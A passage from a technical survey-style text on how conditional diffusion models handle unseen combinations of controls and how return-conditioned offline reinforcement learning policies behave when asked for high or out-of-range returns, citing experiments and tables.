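Shape with count was the only pair in the table where neither control improved with coverage. At 75% coverage, shape accuracy was 10.0% and count accuracy was 46.4%. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The layout left gaps of only about 2.5 pixels, but colour with count used the same spacing and reached 97.4%, so tight spacing can't be the whole explanation. The number of different pairings seen in training may also matter. The grid has four shapes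 and three trained counts, so each shape could appear with at most three counts, whereas in the colour experiment each count had appeared with about six colours.

Some of the other failures were near misses. When size was paired with shape at 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one radius, which the models drew about 8% too large, against a tolerance of about 5%.

### When one control leaves its range

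All the requests so far used values seen in training. Sethi and colleagues next asked the 75% models for values outside the trained range. For position and size, training covered horizontal positions up to 7 pixels right of centre and radii from 6 to 14 pixels. The tests used positions 14 pixels right of centre and radii of 16 and 18 pixels.

| Request | Position correct (%) | Size correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
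| Both in range, pairing unseen | 100 | 99.7 |
| Only size out of range | 100 | 21.8 |
| Only position out of range | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Both out of range | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The near-total failure in the last row is expected if both controls extrapolate badly. The row above it is more surprising because moving the position outside its range cut size accuracy from 99.7% to 8.9%, even though the sizes were all in range. An out-of-range size did not affect position accuracy.

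A model with four controls showed the same one-way effect. When size was outside its range, accuracy for position, shape and colour stayed at 100%. When position was outside its range, accuracy fell to 32.0% for shape and 79.5% for size, but stayed at 100% for colour. Two training runs with three controls gave shape accuracies of 20.4% and 59.9% under an out-of-range position, so the effect is consistent in direction but varies in strength.

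The pictures suggest why an out-of-range position affects shape and area but not colour. In the four-control model, 65% of the pictures with only position out of range contained a malformed object that matched no shape. Such an object often has the wrong area too, but it can still have the requested colour. The network may be unable to draw properly in a place where it never learned to centre an object, rather than confusing one control with another.

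Moving one control outside its training range can degrade a property governed by another control that the user did not change, so a test that checks only the first control's property can miss the damage.

### Why some combinations work

The training objective doesn't require a model to handle unseen combinations correctly, so the successes need explaining as much as the failures. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave an early account in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained a diffusion model on simple shapes that varied in three attributes: circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations, a base combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute.

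The model learned the missing combinations in order of distance, the number of attributes by which a combination differs from its nearest trained neighbour. It produced those at distance 1 correctly after around 20 passes through the data. It started producing the one at distance 2, a small blue triangle, correctly at around 40 passes, and the change was rather sudden.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple formula. Suppose a combination needs n separate abilities, and the model has a chance p of acquiring each one at every time step. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

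(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, the chance of having one particular ability after 10 steps is 65%, but the chance of having six is under 8%. After 30 steps these figures are 96% and 77%. The combination seems to appear suddenly because it isn't possible until the slowest ability is learned, which in their model was changing the colour. Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which multiplies the accuracies for the three attributes. Adding them instead gave a smoother curve.

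If this were the only cause, every combination would work after enough training. It may explain some of the poor results at low coverage in the table above, because those models trained for fewer steps. But it doesn't explain why coverage still made a large difference in the experiment with a fixed number of pictures.

Okawa and colleagues also found a case where the formula fails. They changed the training set so that the only small object was a blue triangle. Every attribute value still occurred, but when they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, apparently because it had learned "small triangle" as one thing. Further training on an added combination did not fix this, and in some cases it made the model forget what it had already learned.

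In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference for simple solutions decides which rule a network learns. They trained an image model on four of the eight combinations of background colour, circle colour and circle size, and it drew the other four correctly. To study why, they replaced the image model with a small network that had to copy three input numbers to its output. After training near the same four combinations, the network also copied correctly near the other four. They then forced other networks to copy correctly near the trained combinations but give wrong answers near the rest. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights, the paper's measure of complexity.

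They also proved that if the correct model is the simplest one that fits the training data, training with a complexity penalty will find it given enough data. When the correct model is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks with wrong answers had to fit twice as many examples and a more complicated function, so larger weights are to be expected. The comparison shows that the wrong solutions constructed for it are complex, but a network might still find a simple wrong solution.

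The small triangles are a good test of this account. Write each combination as three digits for shape, size and colour. The training set that worked is 000, 100, 010 and 001, and the one that failed is 000, 100, 001 and 111. Either set is enough to fix a linear rule, and in both cases that rule is to copy the three digits. A model with the preference for simplicity seen in the copying experiment should therefore have succeeded on both. The image model failed on the second, so simplicity for an image generator must differ from simplicity in that toy problem. The variation between random seeds is also hard to reconcile with this account. In the experiment with four shapes and eight colours, models trained on a quarter of the pairings averaged 38% on the missing ones, with a standard deviation between seeds that was just as large, so training does not reliably find a single simplest solution,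 if one exists.

### Controls that act on separate parts of the picture

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes a more mechanical explanation. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel of the noisy picture to make the picture more probable under the given condition. The paper proposes that the model can handle new combinations of conditions when these scores are local, meaning that the change to a pixel depends only on a small set of other pixels, usually its neighbours, and only on the conditions that concern that part of the picture.

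Suppose a model has learned to put an object wherever a location is marked, using only the marks nearby. Even if it was never asked for nine objects in training, each patch of a nine-object picture is a problem it has already learned to solve.

Bradley proved that this kind of locality is equivalent to a particular structure in the pictures. Let condition c_j control its own set of pixels M_j, with no overlap between the sets. The structure requires that

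p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x_rest) · p(x_M₁ | c₁) · … · p(x_M_k | c_k),

where x_rest stands for the pixels that no active condition controls. In words, each condition determines its own region, and the regions are independent of each other.

In the experiments, models trained on rendered scenes with one to three objects and then had to draw more. Each location had often been occupied in training, but never so many locations at once, so the larger scenes combined a very large number of controls in a way the models had not seen. Bradley gave the limit as the largest number of objects for which a model "sometimes succeeds", meaning it drew the full number at least half the time and nearly the full number at least 90% of the time.

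One model received the locations as marks on a grid laid over the picture, and it handled up to seven objects. Another received the same locations as a list of coordinates and handled up to three. A third received a grid with only one of the objects marked and handled up to two. Measurements inside the networks matched this ranking. In the first model, the score near each location depended mainly on the mark at that location, while in the other two it often depended on marks elsewhere or on no mark at all.

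This correlation could have another cause, so Bradley tested it by modifying the third model to process the picture in overlapping patches, each receiving only the marks that fell inside it. With the same training data as before, the limit rose from two to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole picture, the model failed again. Using small patches also raised the limit of the model with the coordinate list from three to nine, although that model often put objects in the wrong place. Even a local model trained only on pictures of single objects could draw up to five.

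The limit is a generous measure, because when the modified third model received nine locations, 351 of 1,024 pictures had exactly nine objects and another 317 had ten. Still, the evidence for this account is better than the evidence for the other two, because changing the proposed cause restored the missing ability.

This explanation applies most directly to controls that have their own region of the picture. Colour, shape and size all affect the same pixels, yet colour and shape combined perfectly at 75% coverage. Bradley suggests that such controls may be separate in the network's internal features instead of in the pixels, but the evidence for this is weaker. In SDXL, a widely used open image generator, Bradley measured how each word shifted the internal activations and compared the directions of these shifts. Full separation requires a similarity of zero between different concepts. The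 similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style. The lower similarity between different kinds is consistent with Bradley's suggestion, but it is still far from zero.

The local account also fits the one-way coupling. Position determines which pixels the other controls act on, so an unfamiliar position also makes the shape and size controls act in an unfamiliar place. An unfamiliar size has less effect on where the object goes. Sethi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

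### Adding scores and training for independence

Instead of asking a network for a combination it has never seen, developers can ask for each condition separately and add the results. If two conditions act independently, the score for both together is

s(x | c₁, c₂) = s(x | c₁) + s(x | c₂) − s(x),

where s(x) is the score with no condition. This needs no training data for the pair. Soiffer and colleagues explain why it often fails anyway.

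The formula holds for clean pictures but generally not for the noisy ones that a diffusion model works on. For example, suppose two bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 0.01 and 100, are combined with weights of one half each. The correct combination has a variance of about 0.02, but adding scores throughout the denoising process gives a variance of 1. Newer sampling methods can correct much of this error by running many samples in parallel and reweighting them.

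The other problem is worse, because the scores themselves may be wrong. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in untreated cells and 3 under either of two drugs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The formula predicts an average of 6 under both drugs together. Only about 0.1% of measurements under either drug alone reach 6, so the network has to estimate scores where it has almost no data. Soiffer and colleagues found that this is often the main source of error when the combination looks unlike any of its components, and that the corrected samplers can amplify it. They conjecture that in such cases no efficient method applied after training can produce the right samples.

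If the conditions control separate pixels, the sampling error disappears, because noise added to one region does not affect the others. The network must still have learned that the regions are separate, which is the property Bradley measured.

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, try to teach it during training. They point out that ordinary training does the opposite when attributes go together in the data. If most of the fours are green, a model that receives only the condition "four" will learn to draw green ones, and adding its score to the score for "pink" then combines two conflicting colours. CoInD adds a penalty to the usual loss. For two attributes c₁ and c₂, the penalty is the average of

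‖ s(x | c₁, c₂) − s(x | c₁) − s(x | c₂) + s(x) ‖².

CoInD's penalty is zero exactly when the addition formula holds. A weight λ sets the penalty's strength relative to the ordinary objective. With more than two attributes, CoInD applies the penalty to pairs of them, which limits the computation needed.

Gaudi and colleagues tested CoInD on handwritten digits in ten colours, using classifiers to check whether each picture had the right digit and colour. When training covered only some of the pairings, adding scores from a standard model produced correct pictures of the missing pairings 7.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for CoInD. That gap exaggerates CoInD's benefit, because giving the standard model both attributes directly produced correct pictures 33.1% of the time.

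The gain was clearer on rendered 3D scenes with six attributes, where training varied one attribute at a time, as in the L-shaped grid. Adding scores from a standard model gave 51.6% correct on unseen combinations, and CoInD gave 91.1%. A CoInD model trained on all combinations reached 95.3%, so the penalty made up for most of the accuracy lost to missing combinations.

On photographs of celebrities, CoInD's gains were small. The training set included smiling women and unsmiling men and women but no smiling men. Given a direct request for smiling men, the standard model produced them 2.5% of the time and CoInD 8.6%. When the models added scores instead, CoInD succeeded 8.8% of the time, the standard model 10.6%, and a method with a separate model for each attribute 24.2%. CoInD's faces were much more realistic than those from either alternative, but most were not recognisably smiling men.

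The penalty also assumes that the attributes are independent in the world. This is reasonable for digits and ink colours, but less clearly so for two drugs that interact, or for size and shape, since a square and a triangle with the same nominal radius cover different areas. In those cases, the penalty could train a model to give a confident wrong answer.

Another option is to show the model an example of the unfamiliar combination. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a trained diffusion model to find familiar patterns related to a single example, then combines them to generate more pictures like it. On coloured digits and celebrity faces, this worked better than using the nearest trained class. But the method requires a correct example, which users who want an unfamiliar combination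 often don't have.

### Predicting whether a corner will work

Two counts that require only the training data, not access to the model, tracked success fairly well in the experiments above. The first is how many different values of the other settings each requested value was paired with in training. The second is how many settings differ between the request and the nearest trained combination. *ConTSG-Bench* (2026) used a similar distance for models that generate time series from attributes. It compared the 20% of test requests closest to the training combinations with the 20% farthest away, and most models did worse on the distant ones. Models that followed their conditions more closely were also more sensitive to distance, so good control on familiar combinations does not guarantee good control on unfamiliar ones.

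Accuracy on randomly withheld pairings can also overstate how well a policy will handle the far corners of the grid. A randomly withheld cell usually has trained cells on several sides, but a far corner has none beyond it and may have none nearby. Policies do sometimes succeed at corners, as with the small blue triangle, but each attribute in that case had only two values, so the corner was just two steps from the training data.

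Knowing how the controls interact inside the model would help more, and developers can measure this without any examples of the unseen combination. Bradley found that models whose scores depended on fewer distant conditions generalised to more objects, and that the same relationship held over the course of training. Gaudi and colleagues measured how far their standard digit models departed from independence. The departure was 0.16 when all pairings were equally common, 0.30 when they were unevenly common and 2.75 when some were missing. Accuracy from adding scores was 98%, 86% and 7% respectively. These are small models with known controls, and nobody has shown that either measure can predict how a large model will behave at a particular unseen combination. For language models, where the controls may be preference weights at their extremes, it is harder even to define which parts would need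 to be separate.

The most direct test is to leave some combinations out of the training data, train several models with different seeds, and measure how they perform on those combinations. This takes a lot of computing and gives only indirect evidence about combinations for which there is no data. If developers can produce correct examples of the combination they care about, they should also put some of them in the training set. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, new pairings helped even when they replaced pictures of familiar ones.

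## Asking a return-conditioned policy for more reward than its data contain

Developers can't add correct examples to the training set when they want a better result than anyone has recorded. This is the usual situation in offline reinforcement learning, where they must train a policy from a log of past runs without further trials, for instance because trials on patients or in traffic would be dangerous. One approach is to train a return-conditioned policy, which learns to imitate the actions taken in past runs with a given return, and then ask it for a higher return than any in the log.

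### From logged rewards to a target

Training starts by labelling every recorded step with its return-to-go. If a run earned rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 2, its return is 10, and the returns-to-go at its four steps are 10, 7, 7 and 2. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and this label. Poor runs are useful too, because their actions are correct examples of what to do when the label is low.

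At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the user supplies a target, say 12. If the policy's first action earns a reward of 4, the program subtracts it and gives the policy a target of 8 for the next step. This repeats until the episode ends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't produce a complete plan at the start, because each step takes account of the rewards received so far.

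Subtracting earned rewards from the target causes problems when the target is too high. In training, the label at the last step is always the last reward. If a user asks for 150 and the policy earns 100 in total, the remaining target at the last step is at least 50, which may be far above any label in the training data for that step.

The effect is stronger in RvS, the method of Emmons and colleagues, which uses a small feedforward network. Its condition is the average reward still needed per step,

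ω_t = g_t / (H − t + 1),

where g_t is the return-to-go at step t and H is the maximum length of an episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the target is 5,000, and the policy earns 4 per step. The condition starts at 5. With 100 steps left it is 14, and with 10 steps left it is 104. A request only 25% above what the policy delivers can therefore end up far outside the training range.

### Why users ask for more

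Logs often come from mediocre policies. In D4RL, a widely used collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning, the "medium" logs for simulated walking robots come from a policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. The "medium-replay" logs contain the runs recorded while training an agent to that level, and the "medium-expert" logs mix medium and expert runs. D4RL scales scores so that random actions get 0 and the expert gets 100.

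Training a policy to imitate medium-quality runs gives a medium-quality policy, but users want an expert one. If runs in the training data with higher return labels had faster strides, asking for a return above any in the data might produce an even faster stride. A target that is too low may just reproduce mediocre runs.

Developers generally set the initial target return above the theoretical maximum to push the policy towards higher rewards, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026). Many published scores for these policies therefore measure how they respond to a target they cannot reach. Developers could find a better target by trying several in the real environment, but offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials.

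### The first results looked good

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known policy of this kind, a transformer that receives the most recent steps as a sequence of tokens. Each step has separate tokens for the return-to-go, the situation and the action. For the walking robots, the policy receives the last 20 steps.

"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" varied the target return over a wide range and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. They matched almost perfectly on the Atari game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy could also follow some targets above the return of the best episode in its data, which the paper took as a sign that the policy can sometimes extrapolate.

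Decision Transformer had no general rule for choosing the target return. For its main Atari results, it set the target to about the dataset's maximum on Breakout and Pong, and about five times the maximum on Q*bert and Seaquest. For HalfCheetah, it used half the expert's return because that worked better.

The Seaquest result is weaker evidence than it looks. The target of 1,450 was about five times the dataset's maximum, so the best recorded episode scored about 290. Decision Transformer averaged 1,129, but the same network trained without a target averaged 969. On Q*bert, the version without a target averaged 2,464, about five times the recorded maximum and slightly more than Decision Transformer's 2,216. Imitation without a target would not normally score so far above its best example, so the recorded and played scores may not be on the same scale. Even if they are, beating the recorded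 maximum doesn't show that the high target was responsible, because the version without a target beat it too.

### One policy collapses and the other levels off

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues mentioned earlier, RvS was the feedforward network that collapsed under high targets, and Decision Transformer was the transformer that remained stable. For that walking robot, RvS collapsed only on the medium-replay log, where it peaked near the best recorded return. On the medium and medium-expert logs, both policies remained stable when the target exceeded the returns in the data.

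One cause was that most runs in the medium-replay log have low returns, so RvS had few examples from which to learn how actions should change as the target approaches the maximum.

They also asked both policies for the expert's return on nine logs from three robots. The averages were close, at 64.6 for RvS and 66.7 for Decision Transformer, but scores on individual logs differed widely. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, RvS scored −0.4, no better than random actions, while Decision Transformer scored 34.5, so a policy that levels off may do so at a low score. The problem isn't limited to logs full of poor runs, because RvS also scored only 16.2 on HalfCheetah's medium log, against 42.5 for Decision Transformer. But on the medium-replay log for Hopper, a one-legged robot, RvS scored 87.7 and Decision Transformer only 56.4.

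The two architectures perform more similarly when developers tune the target return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that RvS matches Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL walking tasks with a small fraction of the parameters, and suggests that the return label matters more than the transformer. That may be true for well-chosen targets, but the choice of network matters for extreme ones.

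### Why the transformer was stable

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that attention layers explain why Decision Transformer and RvS respond differently to target returns not seen in training. Attention builds each new vector as a weighted average of the vectors for other tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. Decision Transformer gives the target its own token, so attention can put almost no weight on an unfamiliar target and still use the state. RvS feeds the target and the state into the same layer at every step, so it cannot reduce the target's weight in this way.

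To test this, they combined the situation and the target at each step into one token, so that attention could no longer use one without the other. Across ten seeds, this version's performance depended strongly on the target and fell quickly once the target was outside the range of the data. This small change removed the stability, which supports their explanation.

Normalisation could also explain the result. Like other transformers, Decision Transformer rescales each token's vector to a standard size. When the target has its own token, rescaling limits the effect of a huge target and does not affect the situation's vector. If the joined token goes through the same rescaling, a huge target takes up most of the vector and the part that represents the situation shrinks. The policy would then have little information about its situation, regardless of the attention weights. Measuring those weights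 would help decide between the explanations. Under either explanation, the original design is stable because an extreme target has little influence.

### Stability without control

Ignoring an extreme target is sensible when no policy could reach it. But if a game has a maximum score of 100 and a policy's score levels off at 60 as the target rises, the user needs to know whether 60 is the best the policy can do or whether it has stopped using the target. The flat part of the response curve looks the same in both cases.

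A policy that doesn't respond to high targets may also respond poorly to ordinary ones. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several return-conditioned policies with targets across the whole D4RL scale. They found large gaps between requested and achieved scores, and on HalfCheetah the policies hardly responded to the target.

Tracking error here is the root-mean-square gap between the target score and the achieved score. On HalfCheetah's medium log, where Decision Transformer usually scores 42.6, its error was 29.2 points. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that followed every request up to 42.6 and then levelled off would have an error of 25.1. A policy with no control input that always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8, which is much closer to Decision Transformer's result.

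This seems to contradict the almost perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported on HalfCheetah, but they used the medium-replay log, which contains runs of many qualities. In Yang and Zhang's test, Decision Transformer's error on that log was 30.9. Even a policy that tracked perfectly up to its usual score of 36.6 would have an error of about 29, because most of the targets were above 36.6. So the error on this log can't show whether the policy follows requests it can meet.

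A policy that ignores the target is imitating its data, and if it does well, it is probably imitating the better runs. To test this possibility, Chen and colleagues trained ordinary imitation policies on only the best 10% of the data and compared them with Decision Transformer. Across eight robot logs, imitation averaged 56.7 and Decision Transformer 56.1. On Atari, where they had much less data, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout, compared with 28.5 for imitation of the best 10%. The return label seems to help more when good runs are scarce, because it lets the network learn from the other runs as well.

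### Changing which runs the policy learns from

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two repairs, one for the data and one for the policy's response to extreme targets. The first makes high-return runs more common in training. If f(r) is the density of runs with return r in the log, and r* is the highest return, they sample a run with a probability proportional to

f(r) / (f(r) + λ) · exp(−|r − r*| / κ).

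The first factor reduces the advantage of common returns, and the second favours returns close to the maximum. In practice they sort the runs into 20 bins by return, use this formula to choose a bin, and pick a run from it at random. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the gap between the maximum return and the 90th percentile.

For example, suppose the maximum is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so κ = 40. A bin around 20 holds half the runs, and a bin around 100 holds 1% of them. The first factor is 0.98 for the low bin and 0.5 for the high one. The second is 0.14 for the low bin and 1 for the high one. Training therefore samples the high bin almost four times as often as the low one, even though it holds one fiftieth as many runs. The low runs stay in the training set, and with RvS this weighting worked better than keeping only the best 10% of runs.

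Weighting alone did not prevent the collapse. On HalfCheetah's medium log it even reduced the score of RvS from 16.2 to 4.0.

### Training the policy to level off

The second repair trains the policy on extreme targets directly. It takes runs from the top 5% of the log, adds a positive random number ε to their returns-to-go, and keeps the recorded actions as the correct answers. For RvS, the extra training loss is the average over these runs and their steps of

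‖a_t − π(s_t, ω_t^ε)‖², with ω_t^ε = (g_t + ε) / (H − t + 1).

The noise always raises the run's initial target to at least the dataset's maximum and, in the robot experiments, to at most about 3,460 above it. If the best run scored 5,000, a run that scored 4,500 would get a label between 5,000 and about 8,460. The policy learns to respond to any label in that range by acting as in the 4,500 run.

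This method widens the training range to include requests for 7,000, but not 20,000. A request for 7,000 no longer requires extrapolation, because the policy has trained on such requests and learned to level off. The choice of which runs receive the noise also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise to all runs, performance on the medium-replay log was poor, because the policy had also learned to respond to extreme targets by copying bad runs.

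With both repairs and the expert's return as the target, RvS's average score rose 18%, from 64.6 to 76.5, and Decision Transformer's rose 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9. About 70% of RvS's total gain came from HalfCheetah, where its performance had collapsed most severely. Its score did not change on Hopper's medium-replay log, where it already did well.

A simpler fix would be to replace any target above the data's maximum with the maximum. This requires no retraining, but the maximum isn't always the best target. On one walking log, RvS did best at 0.8 times the maximum, and on two others at the maximum. The repaired policy, with the expert's return as its target, matched or beat the best of these settings on all three logs. Replacing the target also rules out extrapolation, while the added loss only discourages it. But the repaired policies still don't follow requests far beyond the data, and Nguyen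 and colleagues say it is an open question whether policies can be made to do so, and how.

### Letting the model choose the target

*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) removes the user's target return. Its model predicts the highest return that the data support in the current situation, then predicts an action for that return.

To predict a high return instead of an average one, they use a lopsided version of squared error. If g is the recorded return-to-go, ĝ is the prediction and Δ = g − ĝ, the loss is

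m · Δ² when the prediction is too low, and (1 − m) · Δ² when it is too high.

With m = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error, and the best prediction is the average. With m = 0.99, predicting too low is penalized 99 times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount. If half the runs from some situation earn 0 and half earn 100, the best prediction rises from 50 to 99. The method is called expectile regression, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) had already used it to estimate values from logged data.

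Zhuang and colleagues proved that as m approaches 1, the best prediction approaches the highest recorded return-to-go for that situation and history, and never exceeds it. A smaller m gives rare successes less weight. If 1% of the runs earn 100 and the rest earn 0, the best prediction is 50 at m = 0.99 and 91 at m = 0.999. But a very high m can make the model overfit to a few lucky or unusual runs, and performance sometimes fell at m = 0.999.

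The model makes a new prediction at every step and never subtracts rewards, so the unmet part of a target can't accumulate over the episode. In mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, this worked better than starting the same model with the dataset's maximum return, by 19% in the small mazes and 70% in the medium ones. In the medium mazes, the policy has to combine parts of different runs, which the next section discusses.

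The theorem describes the best possible predictor on recorded data. In an unfamiliar situation, the network that predicts the return must also generalise, and its prediction may be wrong. Users can also no longer ask for a slower or more cautious run. *Reinformer* solves the problem of choosing a target that gives good performance, but it doesn't extend the range of returns that a user can request.

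### When the best action is missing from the data

Even a sensible target may not help if no recorded run contains the right action. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, tested this in an environment with a single situation, where an action a earns a reward of 1 − a², so the best action is 0 and earns 1. They removed all actions between −0.5 and 0.5 from the data, so every recorded reward was below 0.75.

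Decision Transformer did not find the better actions, and predicting the target, as *Reinformer* does, didn't help. Methods with a critic succeeded. A critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Lin and colleagues' method, Action Gradient, starts with the policy's action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the critic's estimate:

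a_new = a + η ∇_a Q(s, a).

Here η sets the size of each move. The policy then takes whichever of these actions has the highest estimate. If the critic has learned the reward exactly and η is 0.1, an action of 0.6 becomes 0.48 after one move and 0.38 after two, which is already inside the gap in the data.

This example is easier than it sounds because the action 0 lies between recorded actions, even though a return of 1 is higher than any in the data. The critic only has to interpolate a smooth curve across the gap. If the data had contained only actions above 0.5, the critic would have had to extrapolate, and the result could have depended much more on the network.

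On nine robot logs, adding Action Gradient to a version of *Reinformer* raised the average score from 78.8 to 84.2. Some of the gain may have other causes, because Lin and colleagues also changed how the model selects its history and took the 78.8 figure from the original paper. On the largest of three simpler mazes, the score fell from 47.4 to 32.2. Larger changes to the actions also hurt performance on some tasks, as one would expect when the critic is wrong about actions it has rarely seen.

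### When the policy's own history becomes unfamiliar

Besides the target, Decision Transformer receives its own recent history, which can also differ from the training data. In training, this history always comes from a recorded run, but at test time it consists of the situations the policy has reached and the actions it has chosen. A small mistake makes the history slightly unusual, which can lead to a worse action and an even more unusual history.

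In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) detected this drift by training a separate network to predict the next situation from the recent history and the chosen action. During Decision Transformer's runs in a medium-sized maze, the prediction error rose above its normal range and stayed there for long stretches. They argue that the error rises before the return falls, so it can serve as a warning.

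Their own policy uses this warning to decide how much history to use. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the model proposes an action based on the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of history.
2. For each length, the program averages the last ten errors in predicting the next situation.
3. It rejects any length whose average error exceeds the 95th percentile on recorded runs that were held out of training.
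4. A critic chooses the best of the remaining actions. If the program has rejected every length, the policy uses only the last step.

In the medium-sized maze, this reduced the longest stretch of high error to about an eighth of what it was when the critic chose among all four actions, and it improved the score. Always cutting the history to one step after a warning did worse, so the longer history was useful when it was reliable.

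The method doesn't directly solve the problem of extreme targets. All four proposals receive the same current target, so shortening the history can remove strange earlier targets but not the current one. The threshold also has no formal guarantee at test time, because the policy's own runs differ from the recorded ones. Gautam and colleagues tested the method only on tasks where the policy receives numbers describing the situation, not camera images.

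### Comparison with value-based methods

Value-based methods learn a critic and use it to favour actions with high estimated returns. They don't need a target return, so users can't ask them for too much reward. But they have a similar weakness, because a critic may greatly overestimate an action that is missing from the data. Offline versions therefore keep the policy close to recorded actions or make the critic's estimates more conservative.

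In 2021, return conditioning seemed to be ahead of value-based methods. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine robot logs, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a leading value-based method. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues used newer versions of the logs and set the target to the expert's return. They reported 80.6 for CQL, 76.5 for their repaired RvS and 66.7 for the original Decision Transformer.

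Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, favoured Decision Transformer over CQL and ordinary imitation when rewards were rare or the data were poor. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison for rare rewards and added a simpler method that imitates only the best runs. On robot logs where the whole reward came at the end, this method averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the simpler method used about half as many parameters and trained about three times as fast.

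The strongest return-conditioned policies now include a critic. In Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, the critic checks whether a higher target leads to a better action. During training, the program shifts the target by a random amount δ and compares the policy's old action a with its new action a′. If the target went up but Q(s, a′) is lower than Q(s, a), or the reverse, it adds a penalty of

|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)|.

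If the order is right, there is no penalty. The method therefore relies on the critic to rank actions, not to predict returns exactly.

The table shows Yang and Zhang's results. The first score column is the average over nine robot logs, and the second is for a medium-sized maze with rare rewards. Tracking error is the average gap between requested and achieved scores on the robot logs, so lower is better. IQL and TD3+BC are value-based methods that don't take a target return. QT and QCS are return-conditioned policies that use a critic to favour high-value actions.

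| Method | Robot logs | Maze | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 4.3 | 21.4 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 10.6 | – |
| IQL | 76.5 | 71.2 | – |
| QT | 89.8 | 78.6 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 81.6 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.0 |

The original Decision Transformer scores about the same as IQL on the robot logs but far lower in the maze. QT and QCS score much higher than both, but they follow the target less closely than Decision Transformer does, because the critic pushes them towards the best action even when the user asks for a modest return. Q-ALIGN DT is the only one of these with both high scores and a small tracking error.

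These comparisons don't show that return conditioning has overtaken value-based methods in general, because IQL and TD3+BC both date from 2021 and the newer policies use a critic themselves. The advantage of a target return is now mainly control over the policy's behavior. Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT on ordinary HalfCheetah runs, then specified particular running speeds by converting each one into a target return. Its average return on this task, where values closer to zero are better, was −142, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer.

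Q-ALIGN DT proves that as the requested return grows without limit, its policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Its response would then level off at the best behaviour the critic can identify, instead of collapsing. But the proof uses a fixed critic and assumes that the data cover every possible action. Real logs don't, so a critic that overestimates an unfamiliar action could still make the policy choose badly when the user requests a very high return.

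## Why a high requested return can select luck instead of skill

The policies in the previous section did badly mostly when users requested a return higher than any in the log. A return-conditioned policy can also do badly when the requested return does appear in the log, even with unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly. Some recorded runs got a high return through luck, and the policy learns to copy whatever actions came before the luck.

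### What the policy computes

With unlimited data, the policy that best fits the training objective gives each action its share of the logged steps that have the same situation s and return R. Bayes' rule rewrites this share as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

Here β is the data policy (whatever produced the log), and P(R | s, a) is the probability that a logged run earned R after taking action a. The denominator is the same for every action, so the policy weights each action by how often the data policy chose it times how often it led to exactly R. The formula does not use the action's average return.

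Suppose action A always pays 10, while action B pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise pays nothing. The policy that generated the training data chose each action half the time. Only B pays 100, so a policy trained on this data and asked for a return of 100 always picks B, which pays 1 on average. If asked for 10, it would always pick A and earn 10.

The request for 100 is inside the training range, because one logged run in 200 earned exactly that. More data would only strengthen the policy's association between 100 and B.

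The problem usually gets worse towards the top of the range. Suppose instead that both actions have bell-shaped returns, with A averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and B averaging 40 with a standard deviation of 15. If the data policy used them equally, the formula gives:

| Requested return | Chance of choosing A | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | 42.9 |
| 50 | 79% | 47.9 |
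| 60 | 50% | 45.0 |
| 70 | 1% | 40.1 |

Action A is better, but it almost never reaches 70, while about one in 44 runs of B does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a high request favours actions with a high upper tail over those with a high average.

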